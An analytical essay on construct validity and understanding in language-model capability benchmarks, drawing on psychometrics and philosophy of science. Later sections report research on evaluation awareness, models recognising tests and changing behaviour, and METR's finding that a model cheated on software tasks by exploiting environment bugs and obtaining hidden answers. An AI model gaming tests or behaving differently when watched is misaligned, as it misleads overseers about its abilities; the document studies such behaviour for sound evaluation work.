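Psychologists have long measured things they can't observe, such as intelligence, and they disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity as foundations for testing language models. Under each account, the evaluator in the repair example would look for different evidence.

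Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a property gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations with other properties and with things people can observe. A test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts. The evaluator would write down the predictions before testing. For example, models that do well on these 1,000 repairs should do well on an independent set of repairs and fairly well at locating faults, but their scores should correlate only weakly with how well they console a grieving person. Agreement between related tests is called convergent validity, and a lack of correlation between tests of distinct properties is called discriminant validity.

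Checking correlations of this kind requires scores from many models, so the evaluator can't do it with 1,000 verdicts on one model. Even if every prediction held, the result would describe how the test behaves across models. The model under test might still have scored 50% in an unusual way.

Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane moved attention from the test to the interpretation of its scores. On their account, the evaluator sets out the argument that leads from a score to a conclusion and gives evidence for each step. For a company that wants to use the model, the argument might run from correct verdicts to a 50% success rate on these tasks, then to a similar rate on other tasks of the same kind, then on the company's own programs, and finally to the decision to adopt the model. Drawing the 1,000 tasks at random from a larger pool would support the second step, and a trial on the company's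 programs would support the third. The final step depends partly on how much harm a bad repair would do, so the same score may justify adopting the model at one company but not at another.

Freiesleben objects that this account explains little about what the test measures. He also repeats earlier critics' complaint that the account makes validity too broad. If validity also depends on the ethical and practical consequences of using a score, it's hard to say where anyone establishes that the test is valid.

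Denny Borsboom and two colleagues gave the strictest account in 2004, under which a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. In the repair example, the models would need to have some skill at repair, and having more of it would have to cause higher scores. If newer models score higher only because they have seen more published repairs, the test is not a valid measure of that skill. Its scores could still correlate strongly with those on other coding tests, because those tests might have leaked too.

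Freiesleben thinks this requires more than anyone can currently show about language models. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. He also finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal property, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning.

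He therefore prefers the network, which gives a capability a definite meaning without requiring proof that the capability exists as a thing inside the model. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build and validate a benchmark for each narrow task and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. Then they would check, across many models, whether that score correlates with scores for working memory but not emotional intelligence. When the results conflict with the theory, they would revise the benchmarks or the network, much as physicists revised instruments and theory together.

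The main objection is that nobody knows enough to build such a network. Borsboom and his colleagues had argued that relations of this kind can pin down few, if any, of the theoretical terms in psychology. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggled because they couldn't easily test the same people on many different abilities, whereas a language model can take as many tests as researchers want. This reply deals well with a shortage of data, but less well with a shortage of theory. He accepts that when the results conflict with the network, the conflict doesn't show which is wrong. If repair scores don't correlate with scores for locating faults, the tests may be poor, or language models may be able to repair programs without being good at locating faults. An evaluator whose network consists of guesses has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

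A theory borrowed from human psychology would fill the gap if it fitted language models. Freiesleben defends borrowing one as a starting point because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues against importing whole theories of human ability because language models, unlike people, can memorise test answers from vast training sets and score predictably higher as they get larger. He also describes how Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 language models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. They couldn't get an acceptable fit and ended up with a statistical model dominated by one general factor. The benchmarks weren't designed around the theory, so this result doesn't refute Freiesleben's proposal, but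 it suggests that theories of human ability won't transfer without a lot of work.

His argument is strongest for capabilities whose meaning people dispute, such as reasoning or moral judgment. Engineers mostly agree on whether a program works, so an evaluator of software repair could reasonably set out an argument like Kane's and test each step. Neither approach would necessarily explain why the model succeeds. Freiesleben grants that agreement with a network does not meet Borsboom's causal standard, but he adds that a causal structure, if one exists, should produce correlations that researchers can look for. To learn what success depends on, an evaluator needs the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom and his colleagues demanded, even if they were wrong to require it for every valid test.

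### What benchmark designers report

Few designers of language-model benchmarks come close to meeting any of these standards, according to the largest review to date. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring methods it used, and what its designers claimed.

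About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something whose meaning is disputed or unclear, such as harmlessness. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. About 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar capabilities, which is a minimum step in checking whether related tests agree. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

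The choice of tasks was another weakness. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers, which language models find difficult. Some benchmarks also measure skills their designers didn't intend to test. About a fifth require answers in a specific format, and a model that fails to produce it may lose marks for a problem it has solved. The reviewers recommend testing such skills separately.

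The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so coding many of the categories required judgment. The review also covers only published research, and companies' private evaluations may be better or worse. But "offered any evidence" is a lenient standard, and 53% is low enough that only a very large coding error would make the true figure reassuring.

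### Whether tests of one capability agree

Some researchers have begun to check convergent and discriminant validity directly. Kearns explains that if scores on mathematics benchmarks correlate as strongly with scores on geography trivia as with each other, the mathematics scores may reflect only a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on almost all the tasks were correlated, with an average correlation of 0.64 between two kinds of task, or 0.48 after he controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters. In a standard statistical model that explains test scores by a few underlying factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common.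 Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets a model's size influence the underlying factors and relates those factors to scores through an S-shaped curve from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. He interprets them as abilities that emerge as models get larger, starting with simple counting and parsing, followed by logical steps and common sense, and then reasoning that requires tracking many changes.

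The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than Kearns suggests. He credits the inclusion of model size with exposing the dominant factor as an illusion, but the factors were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he used the S-shaped curve without model size. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. He also tested whether his capability estimates could predict the best models' scores on a kind of task that he had left out. Their average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method, and they did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). All the tasks were multiple-choice questions from one collection, and Kearns named the abilities by looking at which tasks went together. He has shown how researchers could measure the relations between tests, but his results do not establish which capabilities the models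 have.

Tests that share a name may agree even less. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) examines how language models respond to signs that they are being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently after release. The researchers ran eight experiments on 37 openly available models from seven families, though most experiments used only some of the models.

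In one experiment, researchers asked 37 models to tell test conversations from real ones. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 models did better than chance. But test conversations often have a recognisable format, such as multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used prompts whose format no longer showed whether they were tests, the score of one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had apparently been detecting the format of a benchmark.

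In another experiment, 35 models received harmful requests with different framings. They complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. Because compliance fell under both framings, the models may have become more cautious whenever a prompt drew attention to the stakes, rather than only when they knew someone was testing them. The result also matters for the conditional analysis, because it shows that a remark about grading can change how often a model attempts a task.

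Nayan and colleagues then compared results across the experiments and found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was statistically significant, a strong negative correlation (−0.79) between detecting tests and resisting changes in framing. They also found that a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could still separate test prompts from others almost perfectly after rewording had pushed the model's own answers below chance. The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness has at least three weakly related parts and that no single score for it can predict how safely a model will behave after release.

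The 14 correlations that weren't significant don't prove that those measures are unrelated. With at most 37 models, many of them small and close to chance at detecting tests, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models also had at most 32 billion parameters, and the measures might agree better in the most capable systems. The change in format is stronger evidence, because the same model passed one test of an ability and failed another that controls for an obvious shortcut. Even with a perfect classifier, an evaluator who ran only the first test would have misjudged what the model could do, although the score was correct.

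## Detection, understanding and the case for reliability alone

An evaluator with an accurate classifier and well-chosen tasks may know that a model can repair software without knowing why it can. Philosophers likewise distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why. This distinction supports a short argument that reliable verdicts alone don't give evaluators an understanding of a capability. The main replies don't defeat the argument, but its conclusion is modest. Reliable verdicts can still justify believing a result, and verdicts from well-designed comparisons are some of the best evidence about what a model's success depends on.

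### The barometer and the chicken sexer

When a barometer's reading falls quickly, a storm often follows. People can use this to predict storms without knowing anything else about the weather. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. Philosophers of science use this example to show that one thing can be excellent evidence of another without explaining it.

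Someone who knows only that low barometer readings precede storms will wrongly expect a storm when climbing a mountain. The reading falls during the climb because air pressure decreases with height, even in fine weather. A person who knows that a barometer responds to air pressure can predict this drop without having carried one uphill.

A classifier's verdict can be evidence of a capability without explaining it. When a test suite accepts a repair, that is good evidence that the repair works, but it doesn't show how the model came to write it. Changing the verdict also wouldn't change the program, which would still crash if an engineer relabelled a failure as a success in the results file.

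The other standard case comes from the theory of knowledge. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks soon after hatching, when most people can't tell them apart. In the version philosophers tell, an expert sorts the chicks correctly almost every time but has no idea how. Philosophers who think knowledge requires only a reliable way of forming true beliefs say this person knows that a given chick is male, while those who think a knower must be able to give reasons disagree. Both sides can agree that the expert can't explain the result.

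Chick sexers often look at a small structure inside the chick's vent. In 1987, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar found that after brief instruction about its shape, beginners could classify photographs about as well as experts. The beginners learned to tell males from females without learning why a chick is male, which depends on its sex chromosomes. Similarly, an evaluator who found out how a language-model judge recognises working repairs would still not know how the model under test produces them.

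### What understanding requires

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining something means answering "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions about it. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without interfering with the second in any other way, would change the second under at least some conditions. Changing the air pressure would affect whether a storm occurs, but moving a barometer's needle would not. The relation doesn't have to hold everywhere. For example, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it fails once the weight is great enough to deform the spring, but it is still useful for explaining what happens below that limit.

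Alison Hills is more concerned with what the person who understands can do. In "Understanding Why" (2016), she lists several abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and working out the result from the reasons or the reasons from the result. The person must also be able to do this in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. If a developer tells an evaluator that the model repairs a program more often when the fault report names the faulty function, the evaluator can repeat this without understanding it. An evaluator who understands it will expect a line number to help as well, because it also shows where the fault is.

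Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that understanding a subject means holding a connected body of commitments that answers to the facts and supports further inference and action. The commitments include methods and standards as well as beliefs, and some may be false if they are useful simplifications, such as treating gas molecules as if they had no size. On her account, an isolated truth about function names would not be enough for understanding. That truth would have to fit with what the evaluator knows about the model's tools, training and results on other tests, and the evaluator would have to revise something if a new result conflicted with it.

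These accounts differ in important ways. Woodward describes what makes something an explanation, Hills describes the abilities of a person who has grasped one, and Elgin allows more falsehood than many philosophers would accept. But each of them requires more than a correct belief that the model succeeds. Together, they suggest a working test for evaluators:

- Can the evaluator explain the successes and failures they have observed?
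- Can they predict how the results would change if the task, the model or the conditions changed?
- Can they say where their claim about the capability stops holding?

In the repair example, an evaluator might claim that the model succeeds mainly when the report gives the fault's location. This would explain why it repaired a difficult fault whose report named the function but failed on an easier one whose report described only the symptoms. If the claim is right, removing function names from the reports will lower the pass rate, and a good search tool will recover some of the loss. The claim should no longer hold for programs short enough for the model to read every line easily. If further tests confirm these predictions, the evaluator understands that part of the capability fairly well. If the pass rate stays the same without the names, the explanation was wrong.

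An evaluator needs to pass all three parts. Someone could train another AI model to predict accurately which repairs will succeed on new tasks. Without an explanation of those predictions, the evaluator would be like a person who can forecast rain with a barometer but doesn't know why it works. A fluent explanation that leads to no correct predictions doesn't show understanding either.

### The argument in premises

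The case against relying on verdicts alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An evaluator understands a capability only if they can correctly answer what-if questions about it, using a grasp of what success depends on.
2. From a reliable verdict, the evaluator learns whether one output succeeded.
3. Knowing which outputs succeeded doesn't by itself settle what would happen if the task, the model or the conditions were different.
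4. Therefore, reliable verdicts alone don't give the evaluator an understanding of the capability.

Someone could reject the opening premise by using "understanding" more loosely. An evaluator who learns that a model repaired 500 of 1,000 programs knows more about the model, and some people would call that a small gain in understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding always requires an explanation, as Sullivan notes in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. The argument doesn't apply to this looser sense, which is little help to a developer who wants to know whether withholding internet access would remove the capability.

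Many classifiers produce more than a label, so the claim about verdicts may also seem to understate what they offer. A test suite records which tests failed, and an expert may mark each point of a rubric separately. If the record shows that a repaired program still crashes when it opens an empty file, an engineer can see what is wrong with the repair. But the record doesn't show why the model failed to handle empty files, or whether it would have handled them with a different prompt.

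The argument depends mostly on the claim that known successes don't settle what-if questions. A list of correct verdicts fits more than one account of how the model succeeded, and those accounts can lead to different predictions. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar point about scientists who use machine learning to find mechanisms in observational data. When the data contain many variables that only stand in for the real causes, many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data. Accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are then not enough to show that a mechanism is the right one. McCormick considers the problem especially hazardous with large language models. An evaluator who asked one to explain the 1,000 verdicts would probably get a plausible answer, but would still have to test it.

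A more accurate classifier wouldn't remove the difficulty. Replacing a classifier that is right 95% of the time with one that is always right would change some of the 1,000 labels, but all of them would still describe the same attempts under the same conditions.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Some philosophers think people ask too much when they demand to see how an algorithm works. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable computational process can justify believing its results even if nobody can follow the process.

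Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys' idea that a process is epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. They take this to mean that the person can't access and check every step of the justification. A program that only prints "hello world" needn't be opaque to someone who knows the computer's circuitry well, but nobody could check every step of a large simulation in a lifetime. If justification required checking every step, scientists could never justifiably believe what such simulations show.

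They therefore look for reasons to trust a simulation outside the simulation, and identify four sources. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against observations. They can also check whether the results persist when they vary the model, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and draw on expert knowledge.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to machine learning. He defines belief in an algorithm's output as justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced that output. A reliable algorithm is one that tends to produce true outputs most of the time, and a good record alone doesn't establish this tendency. Evidence of this tendency includes the algorithm's technical performance, its connection to scientific knowledge and practice, and the testing and debate through which a community comes to accept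 the algorithm. He compares this with a microscope, which people trust because of the laws of optics used to build it, the skill of its users and the scientists who check their observations.

An evaluator could defend a language-model judge in the same way. Low error rates on labelled repairs, agreement with a good test suite and scrutiny by engineers could together justify believing its verdict that a repair works, even though nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind that verdict.

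Computational reliabilism doesn't conflict with the argument about understanding, which already assumes that the verdicts are reliable. It is about whether the evaluator is justified in believing that a repair works, while the argument is about whether the evaluator can say what the model's success depended on. For example, someone can be fully justified in believing a barometer's forecast without knowing what causes storms.

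In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend opaque methods while keeping these two matters separate. They discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that collects data faster than scientists can analyse it. Its 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2017, and a 2025 publication used observations up to 2021. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, and they argue that astronomers can establish its reliability without being able to interpret it.

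They also think that opaque methods can contribute to understanding, and cite Meskhidze's work on cosmologists who use machine learning alongside simulations of how matter forms large structures. She argues that the cosmologists gain understanding, partly because the simulations already contain knowledge of the relevant physical features. The machine-learning models therefore helped people who already had an explanation to build on, which an evaluator with only a classifier's verdicts lacks.

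Even Durán denies that high accuracy is enough to justify belief. One of his examples is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from identity photographs. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but the score is based on how the network ranks pairs of people, not on the share of labels it gets right. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it wasn't simply memorising photographs.

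Durán argues that the result doesn't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to accepted knowledge about either. This conclusion is sensible but hard to reconcile with his definition of reliability. The network's labels were mostly correct on photographs like those in the study. To call the network unreliable, Durán has to mean that its outputs wouldn't be mostly true across some wider range of people and photographs, and he has to specify that range.

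### Reliable over what range?

Epistemologists call this difficulty the generality problem. Any judgment belongs to many types, which can have different error rates. When a judge accepts a repair, its verdict may be at once a judgment of computer code, of a long repair to a Python program, and of a newly released model's work. The judge's specificity might be 0.95 for code in general and 0.80 for the new model. Reliabilists need a reason for using one figure rather than the other to decide whether the evaluator is justified in believing the verdict.

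Durán borrows the philosopher William Alston's formula that a reliable instrument usually gives favourable results over "an appropriate range of cases". He accepts that some algorithms are reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which analysed cancer patients' records and recommended treatments. IBM presented it as a success in the United States, although Durán notes reports that many of the company's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgment. Differences in medical practice may account for some of that disagreement, but hospitals there still couldn't assume that the American results would carry over.

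Statistics gives a clear answer about reliability only in a narrow range of cases. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that accuracy on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future cases from the same probability distribution. If the cases come from a different distribution, this guarantee no longer applies, and researchers proceed largely by trial and error, using knowledge of the field, data from elsewhere and repeated retraining.

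Grote and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman. He argues that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as the range of circumstances is large enough that its correct output isn't an accident. This narrows the problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar. Two repairs can be alike in length, programming language or type of fault, but only similarities that affect the classifier's errors matter. An evaluator who wants to use the classifier on repairs beyond the labelled ones therefore needs to know something about what those errors depend on.

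Grote and colleagues also worry that computational reliabilism may presuppose what it is supposed to provide. Two of its safeguards are a field's standards for using a method and the judgment of the field's experts. These work well where the field is orderly, but machine learning often disrupts the standards of the fields that adopt it. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. The worry is fairly strong for capability evaluations, a young field in which Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks come without any evidence of construct validity.

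Doboszewski and Elder give the most practical answer. They propose conditions for trusting an algorithm's results in astronomy:

- The training data should be diverse enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers should track biases that their choices may introduce.
- They should test the algorithm in a domain they have already explored by other means, and trust it on its own only there.
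- In a new domain, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

They illustrate a failure of diversity with an algorithm that could estimate the overall density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. But when researchers trained it on galaxies from one family of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another, and its opacity made it hard to find out why.

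The conditions rule out some attractive results. An algorithm called PRIMO produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original, using patterns learned from physical simulations to fill in what the telescopes missed. Doboszewski and Elder wouldn't rely on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no other method can confirm them. PRIMO is also difficult to compare with the earlier methods, because it uses some of their results as assumptions and analyses the same data.

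An evaluator could apply these conditions to a judge that engineers have checked on repairs to small programs. The judge could grade more repairs of that kind unaided, but for large programs the evaluator would want agreement with an independent method, such as a new test suite or a panel of engineers. A second judge built on the same language model would add little. This is a good way to decide when to trust a verdict without looking inside the judge, but it wouldn't explain why the model under test repairs some large programs and fails on others. Some people would argue that a release decision requires only detection, which could be true even if verdicts provide no understanding.

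### Verdicts from varied conditions

A more direct reply is that known successes can help answer what-if questions. Evaluators usually have more than one verdict and know which task each belongs to. If the tasks differ in informative ways, the pattern of successes and failures may show what success depends on.

In the repair example, 600 of the 1,000 faults might each lie within a single file, and the other 400 might each span several. If the model repairs 420 of the single-file faults and 80 of the others, its success rates are 70% and 20%. The evaluator can use these two rates, but not the overall rate of 50%, to estimate how the model would perform on a different mix of faults. At a company where 80% of faults span several files, the model should repair about 30% of all faults (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%), as long as the company's faults are otherwise like those in the test.

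This is useful what-if information, but it doesn't show that the number of files causes the failures. Multi-file faults may also occur in larger programs or have vaguer reports. To separate these explanations, the evaluator could take 200 programs with single-file faults and split the faulty code across several files without changing what the program does. If the model still repaired 136, or 68%, the number of files could explain very little of the original gap. Woodward would count this as an intervention because it changes one feature and leaves the others alone. Later experiments on task demands use the same idea.

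The evaluator learns this from verdicts, so output classifiers do contribute to understanding, but the comparison depends on their reliability. If a model repaired 40% of the faults in each group, and the classifier had a specificity of 0.95 for both groups but a sensitivity of 0.90 for single-file repairs and 0.60 for the others, the pass rates would be 39% and 27%. An evaluator who trusted these rates would try to explain a difference in the model's performance that didn't exist.

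But the verdicts alone don't provide this information. The evaluator also had to describe how the tasks differ, suspect that the number of files might matter, and change that feature without changing the rest of the program. A bare list of 500 successes and 500 failures would not have suggested any of these steps. The reply therefore shows that reliable classifiers can help evaluators understand capabilities, but not that they are enough.

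A defender of current practice might object that the argument is trivial because no evaluator works from a bare list of results. This is partly fair, but knowing the tasks as well helps only if they differ in ways that distinguish between explanations. A thousand similar tasks can give a very precise pass rate but almost no information about what would happen if the tasks changed. An evaluator who publishes only a pass rate gives readers even less information than the list would.

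### Sullivan's account of what blocks understanding

The remaining reply concerns what evaluators would have to add to their verdicts. Sullivan disagrees with the many people who assume that evaluators would have to see how the algorithm works. She argues that when scientists cannot understand a phenomenon with an opaque model, the reason is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty.

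She starts with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two types of actor occupy a grid, and each moves to the nearest free space if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves, the grid is segregated, although no actor has a preference for segregation. The model shows how mild individual preferences could segregate neighbourhoods. To establish that this happened in real neighbourhoods, researchers need evidence about how people choose where to live. Knowing which programming language ran the simulation, or which actor moved first, wouldn't help. Years passed before anyone gathered even limited evidence about people's choices.

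Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The next, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict diseases from diabetes to schizophrenia. It was more accurate than earlier methods, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing didn't distinguish the patients who would develop it. If they were right, the network was partly tracking doctors' earlier decisions instead of the causes of disease. Sullivan thinks the network can suggest hypotheses about those causes, but only further research can confirm them.

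The last network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly picked which of two people identified as gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that links sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for such photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. The three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so she attributes the difference to link uncertainty.

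Her view is compatible with the argument about verdicts, which also doesn't depend on classifiers being opaque. Even a classifier that engineers can read in full, such as a test suite, doesn't explain the model's successes.

Critics object that Sullivan separates opacity from weak evidence for the link between model and phenomenon, when the two problems usually occur together. Her comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless, since all three networks are opaque. Sullivan points out that a scientist can use a program that computes factorials without knowing how it works, but the scientist already knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a similarly short description of what a large neural network computes. If researchers don't know which features the network uses, they can't rule out that it succeeds for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon.

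A well-known network that distinguished wolves from huskies supports the critics' point. Grote and colleagues describe how it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. Finding this out revealed both a bad link between the network and the animals and something about how the network worked. The critics add that Sullivan's claim is most plausible for a weak kind of understanding. Deep Patient can show that records contain enough information to predict a disease, or suggest where to look for causes, without explaining why anyone becomes ill.

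In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan answers a related criticism by Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. She accepts that researchers sometimes need to know which features a model uses, but argues that this depends on what they want to understand. She thinks that in most cases they know enough about how a model works in general, and should check it against other models and outside evidence. The model is only a means of understanding the world, so its inner workings matter when they help connect it to what researchers are studying.

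She also gives an example in which the link was real but was the wrong one for deciding treatment. Medical researchers trained a network to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. It correctly classified patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals already gave them treatment that lowered their risk. A doctor who gave them less treatment because of the prediction would have put them in danger. Similarly, an accurate pass rate measured with internet access could mislead a developer about the effect of removing that access.

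Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle and overstates how much machine-learning models explain. Jensen argues that these models capture real dependencies in the data, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind them. She calls this mechanism uncertainty. She compares the models to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in observations without saying what produces it. A table of tides calculated from past tides, for example, can be very accurate without any reference to the moon's gravity.

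Jensen's diagnosis fits output classifiers better than Sullivan's does. Even if a classifier never makes a mistake, so that its verdicts are perfectly linked to success, the evaluator still doesn't know what produces the successes. Sullivan could reply that the uncertain link is between the verdicts and the capability. But to reduce that uncertainty, the evaluator would have to find out what success depends on, which is what Jensen asks for.

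Neither account fully applies to an output classifier, because the classifier isn't a model of the capability. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological models, and argue that people can build machine-learning models with little regard for the theory of the field they use them in. Even so, a scientific model of this kind relates a phenomenon to other things. Deep Patient predicts later illness from medical histories, so its predictions contain information about what tends to come before a disease, and a researcher can look for causes there.

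An output classifier has no comparable information about the model under test. It takes a finished repair and returns a label. Sullivan concedes that people can explain very little with a system if they know only which inputs go with which outputs, and that for a simple classifier, such as one that reads handwritten digits, there may be no explanatory question to answer. An evaluator who varied the classifier's input or studied its workings in detail would learn how it labels different repairs. To find out what the model would have written if the fault report had been vaguer, the evaluator has to change the report and run the model again, or examine the model itself.

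## When the same verdict has different causes

Evaluators can record every outcome correctly and still not know whether a model has the skill being tested. A model may pass a task because it has the skill, because it saw the answer during training, or because it found a way around the work. It may also have the skill and still fail because it refused, had unsuitable tools or held back. Evaluators have seen all of these happen.

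### Three time horizons from one set of runs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's performance on software tasks with a single number, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success, P, to the human completion time, t:

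P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, because P equals one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. It also doesn't show how results vary among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

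In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was about to be released. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol had obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

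| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Its tasks give unreliable estimates above 16 hours, and the intervals are unusually wide. METR (2026) wrote in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but wider for recent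 models. When METR discarded the cheating runs, the top of the interval was 160 times the estimate.

The shape of the curve helps explain why the estimates differ so much. Suppose β is 0.6 and the longest tasks in a test take people eight hours. If a model succeeds at half of those tasks, its horizon is eight hours. At 70% its horizon is about 33 hours, and at 90% it is about 310 hours. These figures are invented, and a real fit uses all the tasks. Relabelling a modest number of runs on the longest tasks can therefore multiply the horizon many times over.

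If METR had one classifier that always recognised a completed task and another that always recognised cheating, it would know exactly how many runs were honest successes, honest failures and cheating. It would still have to choose how to count the cheating, and the result would measure something different depending on that choice.

Counting cheating runs as failures shows how often the model completes tasks within the rules when it chooses its own approach. This underestimates the model's skill if it cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting them as successes shows how often it gets a passing result by any means, which mixes skill at software with skill at finding weaknesses in tests. Discarding the cheating runs shows how well the model does when it follows the rules, but the remaining runs may not be typical. A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck will look better than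 it is, because the evaluator has discarded runs on tasks it would have failed.

Discarding the runs comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which leaves out outputs in which the model wasn't trying to do the task. In Sol's case, this left METR with too little data, including none for several long tasks that would have been among the most informative.

METR needed to know how Sol would have done on those tasks if it hadn't cheated. The direct way to find out is to run the tasks again with the weaknesses removed or with different instructions. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the instructions alone might change the result. Relabelling the existing runs can't show how Sol would have done, and correcting for the classifier's error rates doesn't help when the verdicts are already right.

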